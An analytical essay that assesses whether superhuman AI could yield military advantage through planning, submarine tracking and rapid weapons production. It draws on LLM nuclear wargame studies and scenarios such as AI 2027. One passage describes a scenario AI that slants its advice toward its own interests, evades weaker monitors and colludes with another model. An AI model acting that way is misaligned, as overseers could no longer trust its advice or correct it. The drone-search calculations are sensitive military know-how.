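In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games. On each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention that could be a bluff, and then simultaneously chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The rules of the game decided the winner, and no humans played.

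Against the other models, Claude won eight games out of twelve, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four, but the ranking depended on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, Claude won every game and GPT-5.2 won none, while with one, Claude won 33 percent and GPT-5.2 won 75 percent. A government that had tested them only in games without a deadline would have picked the wrong adviser for a crisis with an ultimatum. None of the three models ever made a concession or withdrew, even when losing badly.

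Twenty-one games is a small sample, and all three models are older than the best ones in *MA-Bench*. A stronger model might win with or without a deadline, but that would show only that it could beat other models at a game Payne designed.

*Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between models, illustrates how much the designer's choices matter. Its early rules made conventional victory harder than intended, and all 18 matches played under them ended in a nuclear win. After the designers changed the rules, 28 of 36 matches did. The models seldom tried for a conventional win, even though conventional wins took about 12 turns on average, compared with 19 for nuclear wins.

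A commander who asks a model the same question twice might also get different answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use and sometimes a non-nuclear option.

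Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human responses to compare with the models' answers, because experts disagree sharply on such questions, but they cite an earlier study of a US–China wargame in which models were sometimes more aggressive than national-security experts. Greater consistency would not show that a model's answers are sound. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions, and it also chose nuclear use most often, though in under 2 percent of its answers.

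### What a better plan is worth

None of these experiments shows that AI is the best strategist a country has. If a later model were, planning would be the strongest case for AI having a military effect without new hardware. Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers, shows why.

If two equal forces of 100 units meet, they destroy each other. If one side's planner instead arranges to fight the enemy's force in two separate halves of 50, the first battle leaves the planner's side with √(100² − 50²), or about 87 units. The second leaves it with √(100² − 50² − 50²), or about 71, and the enemy with none.

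To finish a single battle of 100 against 100 with 71 survivors, a force would need units twice as effective as its opponent's. On these assumptions, the plan has the same effect as doubling the quality of every weapon, which would normally take years of research and production.

The result depends on several assumptions. Every unit must be able to fire at every enemy. The winner of the first battle must reach the second without breaking down or running short of ammunition. Both sides must fight to the last unit. The enemy's two halves must stay apart until the first battle ends, which takes about five and a half hours if each unit destroys an enemy every ten hours on average. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions change.

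| How 100 attackers meet 100 defenders | Result |
|---|---|
| All at once | Both sides destroyed |
| Two separate groups of 50 defenders | 71 attackers left |
| Two groups, with each defender twice as effective because it is dug in | Both sides destroyed |
| Two groups, with each defender three times as effective | Attackers destroyed, 41 defenders left |
| Two groups, but the terrain permits only one-against-one duels | Both sides destroyed |

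Trenches, minefields and well-sited guns could easily make a defender twice as effective, so prepared defences can cancel the whole benefit of a clever plan.

Germany's conquest of France in 1940 is the historical case that best supports the scenarios. Germany had fewer tanks than its opponents but won in six weeks, largely because its plan drew the best French and British troops north into the Low Countries while the main attack came through the Ardennes forest. This strategic effect came mostly from using existing equipment well.

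### An opponent who plans too

The same campaign also supports the other side of the argument. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, points out that the German plan was a huge gamble. If the Allied generals had understood it sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. AGI might identify the best available gamble, but that plan could still fail.

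Weisiger, a political scientist, argues that war limits the value of genius because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes. If the defender chooses by coin toss each night, an attacker who cannot see the passes will pick the open one half the time, however intelligent its planner is. If the defender instead guards the northern pass on 60 percent of nights, a planner who notices can always attack in the south and succeed 60 percent of the time. The defender can remove that ten-point advantage by returning to the coin toss.

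Weisiger makes a similar point about prepared defences. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, so armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. A perfect simulation might find the way through with the fewest losses, but he writes that it "would still be far from free". He adds that a new military AI would probably have blind spots that a determined enemy could find and exploit.

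Thinking faster has limits too. As with targeting, it saves little time when the aircraft or missiles take much longer to arrive than the staff take to decide. A big headquarters benefits more. A corps that spends three days planning and four days moving could act in four days instead of seven, if its commanders accept the plan without long study and its units need no rehearsal. Orders also have to reach the units, and RAND's preference for delegated command applies wherever an enemy can jam the links. Weisiger emphasises other limits, noting that each side in Ukraine answers the other's drones with jamming and nets, and that a force that loses equipment quickly can fight only as fast as factories replace it.

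A supporter of the scenarios could reply that small gains recur in every decision, so a planner does not need a brilliant stroke. Suppose better planning raises the chance of winning each engagement from 50 to 55 percent. The difference would be hard to see in one battle, but over 101 independent engagements, the side with the better planner would win the majority about 84 percent of the time. This is a good reply to the example of the defender who tosses a coin, since real officers have many habits and cannot randomise all of them.

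But the engagements would not be independent. An enemy that keeps losing the same way will change its methods, and the 55 percent may drift back toward 50. If every headquarters uses the same model, its errors will recur as well as its gains, and an enemy that finds one blind spot can exploit it along the whole front until somebody corrects it.

The reply is most convincing in logistics. Deciding which trucks carry which spare parts is a huge planning problem in which the enemy interferes only some of the time. The results are also easy to check, because planners can see whether the fuel arrived. Armed forces could measure the improvement in peacetime and build the kind of track record that Agent-3 builds at OpenBrain. Better supply would probably decide long wars more often than short ones, and it would help most where there is already plenty to deliver.

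### From wargames to wars

Unlike a chess program, which practises on the same game it later plays, a model trained on wargames practises on guesses about how many missiles will hit, how long a battalion will keep fighting and whether an ally will join in. If the Pentagon's simulations share a wrong guess, winning all of them is little more evidence that a model would plan well in a real war than winning one.

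Good planning can make such an error worse. Suppose an attack needs at least eight hits to work, and the simulator's hit rate is 90 percent. Ten missiles would then succeed about 93 percent of the time, so an efficient planner would see no reason to send more. If jamming cuts the real hit rate to 60 percent, the chance of success falls to about 17 percent. A less efficient staff might have sent fifteen missiles out of caution.

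Human generals also learn from imperfect wargames, and few now serving have fought an equal opponent, so an untested model should be compared with mostly untested people. A capable model could also repeat a wargame thousands of times with different hit rates, weather and enemy plans, then choose the option that holds up best. A human staff may have time to play each option through only once. The model's advantage is limited to the uncertainties that somebody thought to include.

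Live exercises would provide better evidence. At the real Fort Irwin, visiting army units use lasers instead of bullets to fight a resident force that plays the enemy and tries to win. The army could give some visiting commanders an AI planner and compare their results with those of commanders without one. Vehicles would break down and orders would arrive late, as they do in war. But each exercise takes weeks, and a fair comparison would need many of them. In *AI 2027*, only about a month passes between OpenBrain's first use of Agent-5 and its conversations with military leaders.

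A commander would also need to know that the planner shares the country's aims, and winning wargames doesn't show this. In the race ending, Agent-5's advice arguably plays down the case for anything against its own interests. Officials would have trouble noticing, since even the honest briefs in *MA-Bench* failed mostly by leaving things out. The obvious precaution is to have a second model criticise every plan. OpenBrain tries something similar by using Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor Agent-5, but Agents 2 and 3 are too weak to follow what Agent-5 is doing, and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side.

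## Tracking nuclear submarines

Even a brilliant war plan can fail against a nuclear power if the attacker does not know where all the opponent's weapons are, and missile submarines are the hardest to find. They are often about 170 metres long and can fire missiles from under water at targets thousands of miles away. In peacetime an attacker already knows where most other nuclear weapons are, because silos, airfields and ports do not move, and Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrison. A country's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, therefore depends heavily on the few submarines at sea. A state whose AI could find all of them would be much closer to a decisive strategic advantage.

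### Drones in 2029 or new sensors in 2040

Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest a few thousand submarine-tracking drones, which would be part of the new arsenals of 2029. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects better sensor networks and better analysis of their data to expose even very quiet submarines, but he gives no year.

In the example from Pruet and colleagues, undersea sensing research runs ten times faster from 2030 and makes a century of progress by 2040. That is eleven years after the arsenals in *AI 2027* appear, and a navy would still have to build and install the sensors after the research is done.

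The two texts also differ on equipment. The approach in *AI 2027* needs many vehicles, perhaps with sensors much like today's, while the OpenAI example depends on sensors that nobody has developed yet. Pruet and colleagues suggest superconductors as one option, since they can detect very small magnetic disturbances, but they need extreme cooling. AI is starting to help in the search for materials that would need less cooling, though no one has confirmed a breakthrough.

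### How hunters find a submarine

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, but sound travels a long way, so submarine hunters mostly listen. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up a submarine's machinery and propeller. It does not reveal the hunter, but it shows only the direction of the sound, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. This works against a silent submarine, but the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo.

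A submarine also slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field and leaves a turbulent wake that may reach the surface and change the wave pattern. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, collected published estimates for these detection methods in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025). His passive sonar figures come from a Chinese naval study of how well American equipment could detect slow-moving Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa.

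| Method | Estimated range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | A quiet, slow submarine makes little noise |
| Passive sonar in a long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | The array cannot move, and an enemy can cut its cables |
| Active sonar | 3.5–5 km for one type in the Yellow Sea | It reveals the hunter |
| Magnetic sensor | About 1 km; some claim 6 km for quantum sensors | The signal falls with the cube of the distance |
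| Radar that looks for wakes | No reliable range against a deep, slow submarine | Wind and depth hide the wake |
| Laser light from a satellite | Upper layers of the sea only | Clouds block it |

Magnetic sensors are severely limited because the signal weakens with the cube of distance. To extend the range from 1 km to 6 km, a sensor would have to detect a signal 216 times weaker, and it would then pick up many more natural disturbances. A satellite moves at about 7 km a second, so its laser would have to fire around 2,000 times a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide with three pulses. Stefanick also notes that clouds cover the Taiwan Strait between half and nearly four-fifths of the time.

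Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes fail to hear one another. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Warming oceans may also be making submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated how sound travels in warmer water and found that detection ranges shrink in most of the areas it covered.

### Better software for existing sensors

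New software is the part of the claim that could most easily meet the scenarios' dates, because a navy could install it on its existing arrays within months. The technical evidence is also strongest for this part. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the main technologies that might expose missile submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI for processing passive sonar data improves detection, and he expects that improvement to be gradual.

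If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. Software that can recognise a signal a quarter as strong therefore doubles the detection range, which could let a navy cover a narrow passage with fewer arrays. The Miyako Strait is about 250 km wide, so covering it would take a row of five arrays if each could detect submarines up to 30 km away in every direction, and three if each could detect them up to 60 km away.

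Detecting a submarine from ten times as far away would require software that recognises a signal a hundred times weaker. Stefanick found that neural networks still do worse as the signal gets fainter against the noise, and that the most successful ones also use knowledge of ocean physics. Conditions in the sea can cancel a large improvement in detection, as they can off the Chinese island of Hainan, where a small change of direction can weaken a sound by another factor of 100 to 1,000.

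A superhuman model could do better than these networks, but greater sensitivity would bring more false alarms, as it would in the search for missile launchers. Searching a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions every hour, nearly all of them about empty water. Stefanick argues that past a certain rate of false alarms, a tracking program loses its targets however much computing power it has, because it joins unrelated noises into tracks that look just like those of real submarines.

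Better processing of sensor data would probably help a country defending its own waters at least as much as a foreign navy hunting submarines there. The defender's fixed sensors record the same waters all year, and it knows where its own ships were, so it can label the recordings and train a model on them. The United States would have far fewer labeled recordings for training a model to find submarines off Hainan.

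### Finding one submarine

A submarine travelling at 5 knots (nautical miles an hour) could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of its last known position 24 hours after a hunter loses contact. That is an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles (π × 120²). A drone that can detect the submarine within 5 nautical miles covers about 79 square nautical miles, so covering the whole area takes about 580 drones. After three days the area is nine times larger and takes more than 5,000 drones.

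A detection range of 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) is generous for a small drone. If the range is only 2 nautical miles, the first day alone requires about 3,600 drones. These figures also leave out the overlap between detection circles, which would add roughly a fifth to the number of drones.

However, drones can move, which helps the scenario considerably. In a random search, the chance of finding a moving target is 1 − e^(−*nwvt*/*A*), where *n* is the number of searchers, *w* the width each one sweeps, *v* their speed, *t* the time and *A* the area. In Stefanick's example, ten American attack submarines hunt five missile submarines. Each target stays in its own known region of 600,000 square kilometres, and two hunters search each region at 10 km an hour, detecting everything within 10 km. After 60 days, the chance that they have found all five is about 10 percent. After about 180 days,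 they have a 95 percent chance of having found any given target and a 77 percent chance of having found all five.

By the same formula, 3,000 drones in place of the ten submarines, with 600 in each region, would have a 95 percent chance of detecting each target in less than three and a half days. This assumes that each drone detects targets within 2 km and moves at 9.3 km an hour. *AI 2027*'s guess of a few thousand drones is therefore reasonable for the search itself, at least in the waters where Chinese and Russian submarines are likely to patrol. American missile submarines use an area about ten times larger, so the same search would take about ten times as long.

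The calculation assumes no false alarms and no resistance. If each drone gets one false alarm per hour of searching and spends two hours checking it, the search takes three times as long. A model that cut false alarms to one every 20 hours would reduce the delay to 10 percent of the search time. Good software could make a drone fleet much more effective, but the fleet would still have to be built.

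### Following without being heard

Finding a submarine once is of little use if it disappears again before the attack. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large underwater drone with an advanced hydrogen and oxygen power source. At 9.3 km an hour, it could travel 2,780 km in about twelve and a half days. At 19 km an hour, it would run out of energy after 560 km, in about 29 hours. A missile submarine can stay at sea for months, so it could outlast several drones. It could also outrun one by speeding up, although it would then be easier to hear.

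The drones would have to work in relays. Stefanick assumes that a drone low on power can signal its replacement from 10 km away, which he considers a high estimate because the signal would be loud. The hunter would need a grid of about 100,000 drones to keep a replacement within that range everywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, plus more in transit or under repair. Covering the 3 million square kilometres he assumes for Chinese patrols would take about 30,000. With only 3,000 drones in that smaller area, each would be about 32 km from the next, and their signals would have to carry that far without the submarine detecting them.

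A small nuclear reactor could solve the endurance problem, but the drone would then need the same quietening as a submarine, and its cost would approach a submarine's. A more practical option is to wait outside a port, which would remove the need for a search. The United States did this with crewed submarines during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, who once commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

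The US Navy kept track of Soviet missile submarines without any AI, which is the strongest historical evidence for the scenarios. But the Soviet submarines were noisy, and the US had 96 attack submarines in 1985, compared with 50 in 2022. Newer Russian submarines are nearly as quiet as American ones. China's are probably noisier but getting quieter.

Defenders can also search for the drones that are looking for their submarines. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in "bastions", guarded waters near their own coasts, where they can use seabed sensors, aircraft, mines and loud active sonar. If a drone took 30 days on average to find a submarine, and the defenders' sensors took ten days on average to find the drone, the defenders would find the drone first 75 percent of the time. An attacker with thousands of drones could accept such losses, but once the defenders captured one, they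 would know to look for others.

Once a drone is following a submarine, the submarine's captain can lead the drone past a line of sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called "delousing". Decoys are cheap too. A loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine may be enough, and Russia has designed an underwater drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 km.

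### Finding all of them

As with a disarming cyber attack, the chance of complete success falls quickly as the number of targets grows. An attacker with an independent 90 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines has only about a 35 percent chance of finding all ten (0.9^10). To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, it would need about a 99 percent chance of finding each one. At the original 90 percent, a country with only two submarines at sea would lose both 81 percent of the time, so a surprise attack on a small fleet in peacetime favours the attacker most.

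Some Chinese articles claim that a new AI detection system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, cited by Asia Times, point out that this would require several connected layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Western specialists quoted by DW also doubt that the system is an immediate threat. Even if the 5 percent figure were right, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten submarines would survive.

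An attacker with a drone following each of the ten submarines could try to wait until all the drones were in contact at once. If each drone keeps contact 90 percent of the time, that would happen about a third of the time, but the attacker would have to know when. Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that only very low radio frequencies, sent from very large transmitters, reach a submerged vessel. A drone could receive an order that way but could not reply. To report its position, it would have to send an antenna to the surface or make a noise, and either could reveal the drone.

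Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that no state can test a disarming strike on the real target, and that even a 95 percent effective strike would leave deterrence in place. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI could make disarming strikes possible, but accepts that the attacker has to destroy all of the defender's weapons, while the defender needs only some of its weapons to survive.

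Pimpale would use missile defence to shoot down whatever a surviving submarine launched. He says the United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. One Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles. If the United States fired all 44 interceptors at them, and each missile had one warhead and no decoys, there would still be about an even chance that at least one missile got through. To tolerate a few missed submarines, his plan therefore adds an even larger hardware programme, with thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

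### Whether the defender's research speeds up too

Experts disagree widely about when the sea might become transparent. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, and Sanchez thinks a threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades. By contrast, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, combined expert judgements about evidence in a probability model and concluded that the oceans would likely be transparent by the 2050s. The ANU School of Cybernetics' summary of this work, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), describes the model as "inherently subjective".

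David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, expects transparency much sooner, in the mid-2030s, because of AI, drone ships and new sensors. *Fluid Foundations* adds that much of the pressure comes from civilian work, such as measuring the climate. Scientists could therefore unintentionally pay for many of the sensors used to track submarines.

The longer forecasts assume that research continues at roughly its historical pace, which is their main weakness as an answer to AGI scenarios. Suppose research ran at its normal speed until 2030 and then ten times faster, as in the OpenAI example. The progress otherwise expected by 2045, the end of Stefanick's 20 years, would arrive in mid-2031, and the progress expected by 2050 would arrive in 2032. A forecast that submarines are safe for two decades is therefore weak evidence about a world with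 superhuman AI researchers.

But faster research would not change the width of the ocean or the rate at which a magnetic field weakens. If both sides had it, it would also help the defender. Stefanick's conclusion depends on all the major powers improving their sensors in parallel, and on defenders being able to install them more easily in their own waters. Pimpale instead expects one country to build a large lead in AI and answer each countermeasure faster than its rival can invent a new one.

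Pimpale's reply is convincing for complicated defences such as jamming, which need constant redesign, but less so for simple ones. A defender with worse AI can still send more submarines to sea, lay mines around a bastion or play recordings through loudspeakers. Pimpale accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace of research, however capable the AI was.

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. If the lead began with *AI 2027*'s superintelligence in December 2027, that would mean between late 2029 and late 2032. The early end just overlaps with the arsenals in *AI 2027*. Pimpale assumes a much less capable AI, so a superintelligence might be quicker, but his plan also requires enormous numbers of satellites and interceptors. The drone fleet alone would need mass production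 and crews or machines to maintain it at sea.

### The effects of doubt

An attacker needs to be almost certain of success, because a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could be enough to deter an attack. On this view, detection could improve greatly without making any leader willing to start a nuclear war.

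A government that thinks its submarines have a 30 percent chance of being found will not consider them safe enough, and it may act long before an attacker would dare to. It could build more submarines, enlarge its land-based forces or plan to launch its missiles as soon as radar shows an attack coming. Planning to launch on warning is quick and cheap, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of AI-coordinated vessels could change the prospects for arms control and undermine efforts to reduce nuclear risks.

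Doubt can also have a more useful effect for the side that causes it, which is to keep enemy forces close to home. Stefanick points out that ships and attack submarines guarding a bastion cannot fight elsewhere. A few dozen American drones near Hainan might persuade China to hold back part of its navy during a war over Taiwan, even if they never followed a missile submarine for more than a day. A navy could achieve this strategic effect with far fewer drones than *AI 2027* describes.

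The drones could also provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. Chinese officers who found one following a missile submarine would not know how many others they had missed, or whether those were waiting for an order. During a conventional war, they might conclude that the United States was about to destroy their second-strike forces, and advise their leaders to launch the missiles while they still had them.

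## Drones, missiles and robots in large numbers

Factories would have to build the missiles, interceptors, ground robots and thousands of undersea drones in the scenarios. Most scenario writers say little about how a country could make them in time, but *AI 2027* gives a short argument with numbers that readers can check.

### From cars to robots

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by February 2028 and can buy the factories it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares. The United States makes about a million cars a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the car factories switched to making robots, they might produce 100,000 a month, and project a million a month by mid-2028. The race ending reaches that rate at the end of 2028.

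Superhuman AI directs the work. It watches factory workers through cameras and tells them exactly how to install each piece of equipment. Other copies call suppliers to track every delivery. In the race ending, people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the new zones for very high pay and get instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

The estimate of 100,000 treats one robot as equivalent to one car. The scenario gives no calculation for the tenfold increase that follows. Even if the converted factories reached 100,000 a month by the end of February, output would have to double about every five weeks to reach a million by the end of June.

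Nearly all of the increase in 2028 would have to come from existing factories and suppliers, because robots building more robots could not produce such fast growth. Kokotajlo and colleagues think an economy made up only of robots would double in about a year, so a tenfold increase would take more than three years. They base this partly on Tesla's Shanghai factory, which makes 750,000 vehicles a year, weighing about 1.5 million tons in total, and probably weighs less than a million tons itself. They expect faster growth early on because the robot factories can buy parts and equipment from the ordinary economy.

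A tenth of American car production weighs about 200,000 tons a month, as much as nearly three million humanoid robots of 70 kilograms each, so making a million robots a month is possible by weight. But a humanoid robot needs a motor at almost every joint. At 30 motors per robot, a million robots a month would require 30 million motors, which the presses that stamp car doors cannot make.

The million units made each month also include autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment, some of which cannot move. If a tenth of the units were weapons, the armed forces would receive 100,000 weapons a month.

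| Assumption | Support in the scenario | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Owners hand over their factories quickly | High profits, OpenBrain's wealth and government backing | Carmakers have commitments to customers and suppliers |
| A robot needs about as much factory capacity as a car | None beyond the estimate itself | The two need different parts and machines |
| New designs need little physical testing | Excellent simulations, and data from robot fleets built by 2027 | American companies had sold few humanoid robots by the end of 2025 |
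| Suppliers can increase output as fast as the factories | AI tracks every part | Tracking a shortage does not end it |
| New workers can do skilled jobs | AI guides each step | Some manual skills take practice |
| Regulation causes little delay | Special economic zones | Some safety rules exist because explosives and batteries catch fire |
| Armed forces can use the robots on delivery | The Pentagon gets first choice | Units need training, spare parts and transport |

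AI 2027 guesses that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as in the Second World War, though it acknowledges that no country has ever done it this fast. It cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time. The scenario takes this claim "with a massive grain of salt" and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

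Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, completed the first bomber there in autumn 1942 and was making about one an hour by 1944. At five times that speed, those three years would become about seven months, so a plant begun in February 2028 would reach full output in September, between the dates in the two endings. However, Willow Run was a new plant, and existing plants that switched to simpler products were faster.

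Parts are a more serious weakness. Chinese companies took nearly 90 percent of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity. Two of them sold more than 5,000 robots each, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. China also makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and robot joints, and has restricted exports of rare-earth minerals since 2025. In *AI 2027*, the United States would need tens of millions of motors a month while in an arms race with China, the main supplier of their magnets. An AI could design motors without rare-earth magnets, but somebody would have to build the plants to make those motors.

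### From a finished design to a trained unit

Suppose an AI finishes the design of a new attack drone this afternoon. A good deal of work remains before a unit can use it:

- Testing: engineers fly prototypes in wind, rain and radio jamming. They also check that the warhead explodes at the target and not in the lorry.
- Tooling: toolmakers cut the moulds and build the fixtures that hold each part in place on the production line.
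- Parts: suppliers increase their output of motors, cameras, chips and frames, often while serving other customers.
- Explosives and batteries: chemical plants make both. With a kilogram of explosive per drone, a million drones a month would need 1,000 tonnes.
- Communications: the drone needs radios that resist jamming, or enough software on board to fly without them.
- Training: crews learn to launch the drones, avoid hitting their own side and work with other units.
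- Maintenance: technicians replace damaged parts and ageing batteries, so the factory also has to make spares.

AI could shorten each of these. Simulations might reduce the number of prototypes needed, and an AI planner working around the clock could order tools while the tests are still going on. If a test then revealed a fault, the factory would have to scrap some of those tools, which might be acceptable in an arms race.

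Fairly simple software already helps drones cope with lost signals, without a superhuman model. Paul Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes Ukrainian drones that fly the last several hundred metres to a target on their own if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Others navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures.

A shortage of parts can delay production even when a design is finished, as a current Pentagon program shows. Eleven companies made the leaderboard of the Drone Dominance Program's competition, which ended in March 2026. The Pentagon wanted thousands of small attack drones from them, which pilots steer through an onboard camera. Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that shortages were slowing deliveries by August, although all these companies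 already had drones good enough to do well in the competition.

### How long fielding takes now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reports the slowest times. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, including missiles, aircraft and submarines. The average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years. GAO expects it to rise further, because several programmes have postponed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates.

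The Pentagon also has a rapid acquisition route, which is supposed to take five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology. GAO found that seven of eight such programmes still on the route needed to develop their technology further.

These delays are weak evidence about physical limits, because much of the 12 years goes on research, redesign and paperwork, the tasks a superhuman AI should speed up most. GAO also reports that most programmes struggle with staffing, and AI engineers could fill some of those gaps. But according to the Pentagon's reform strategy of November 2025, the department had no fully funded route for delivering a complete kill chain within 24 months, even from products already on the market. By comparison, *AI 2027* allows about three months for a robot army with new designs.

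Uncrewed combat jets, which fly alongside piloted fighters, are a more modern example. In 2024, the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first ones. It now aims to have 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems within two years. It planned to spend $1 billion on the program's first two years (Robertson 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*). Scharre writes that the program produced only hundreds of systems. He blames an industry that has spent decades making expensive weapons in small numbers, and a commercial drone market dominated by the Chinese company DJI. The Pentagon does not want to depend on Chinese equipment, so it pays far more for American drones, many of which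 still contain Chinese parts.

The pace has improved since. The United States deployed its first squadron of one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact, to the Middle East in December 2025, according to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). Of the more than 25,000 systems delivered, more than 24,000 are defences against drones, and the rest are about 1,300 attack drones and 100 sea drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Together they cost about $782 million.

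### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has done far better with simpler equipment. In 2023 it was losing about 10,000 drones a month, according to a British estimate cited in *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), and its president set a target of making one million in 2024. Vision of Humanity puts production in 2025 at nearly five million, about 40 times Ukraine's annual losses in 2023. Scharre gives four million a year and Lacey gave eight million, so the total is uncertain. All three figures are far above the 50,000 drones that Scharre says the US Army is acquiring.

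| Equipment | Pace |
|---|---|
| Costliest US weapon programmes | More than 12 years on average |
| US uncrewed combat jets | 500 planned by 2032, eight years after the choice of builders |
| Replicator | Thousands planned within two years; hundreds produced |
| Attack drones for US forces in the Middle East | About 1,300 in 2026 |
| US armoured vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan | 10,000 in about 18 months |
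| Ukrainian drones | Four to five million a year, by most of these estimates |

Five million drones a year is more than 400,000 a month. *AI 2027*'s figure of a million a month is about two and a half times that, which is not absurd for small, cheap drones. The figure is much harder to believe for the scenario's new robots, which match or exceed human dexterity in most movements.

Ukraine could expand drone production so fast because its drones use hobby-market parts, and because soldiers at the front tested each version within days and reported what failed. A government at peace would find it hard to copy those tests. Most of the drones also have a short range, so they suit a front line inside the country that makes them, whereas American forces defending Taiwan would have to bring theirs across an ocean.

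In Ukraine, drones cause most Russian casualties and make it dangerous for either army to gather in one place. Russia has also built tens of thousands of drones from Iranian designs. Mass production changed how both armies fight, but by June 2026 neither side had won or gained a lasting advantage from it.

The armoured vehicles in the table are the best sign that the United States could move faster without superhuman AI. Roadside bombs had been killing American soldiers for years when Robert Gates, then defence secretary, made the vehicles a priority in 2007. The military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half. They were far more complicated than hobby drones, but manufacturers already knew how to build them.

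Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, that America's problem with military AI is institutional, not technological. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists political obstacles and oversight alongside industry, testing and integration. If they are right, a superhuman AI engineer might help less than a defence secretary who insists on results. The Pentagon plans to spend over $1 billion on 340,000 drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each. The Army wants at least a million drones by 2028.

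### A schedule of 36 months

Part of the scenarios' claim is easy to accept and part is disputed. Suppose, for example, that a new drone needs 18 months of design, 6 months of testing, and 12 months of production and training. It reaches trained units after 36 months.

If AI makes design *a* times faster and everything after design *b* times faster, the total in months is 18/*a* + 18/*b*.

| Speed-up of design | Speed-up of testing, production and training | Total |
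|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36 months |
| 5 times | None | 21.6 months |
| 50 times | None | 18.4 months |
| Unlimited | None | 18 months |
| 50 times | 1.5 times | 12.4 months |
| 50 times | 3 times | 6.4 months |
| 50 times | 5 times | 4 months |

Designing new weapons 50 times faster roughly halves the schedule. After that, even instant design would save only another 11 days, while speeding up the rest of the work threefold would save a year. So people who expect AI research to accelerate enormously can still disagree about whether new weapons would take six months or eighteen.

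The last row uses the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and colleagues assume for factory conversion. It gives four months, close to the three months in their story. Their dates are consistent with this speed-up but depend on it far more than on how intelligent the AI is.

A more complicated weapon would take much longer. If half of GAO's 12 years were design, making design 50 times faster would still leave more than six years. If the rest also went three times faster, the total would be about two years and one month, which is longer than the whole arms race in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending.

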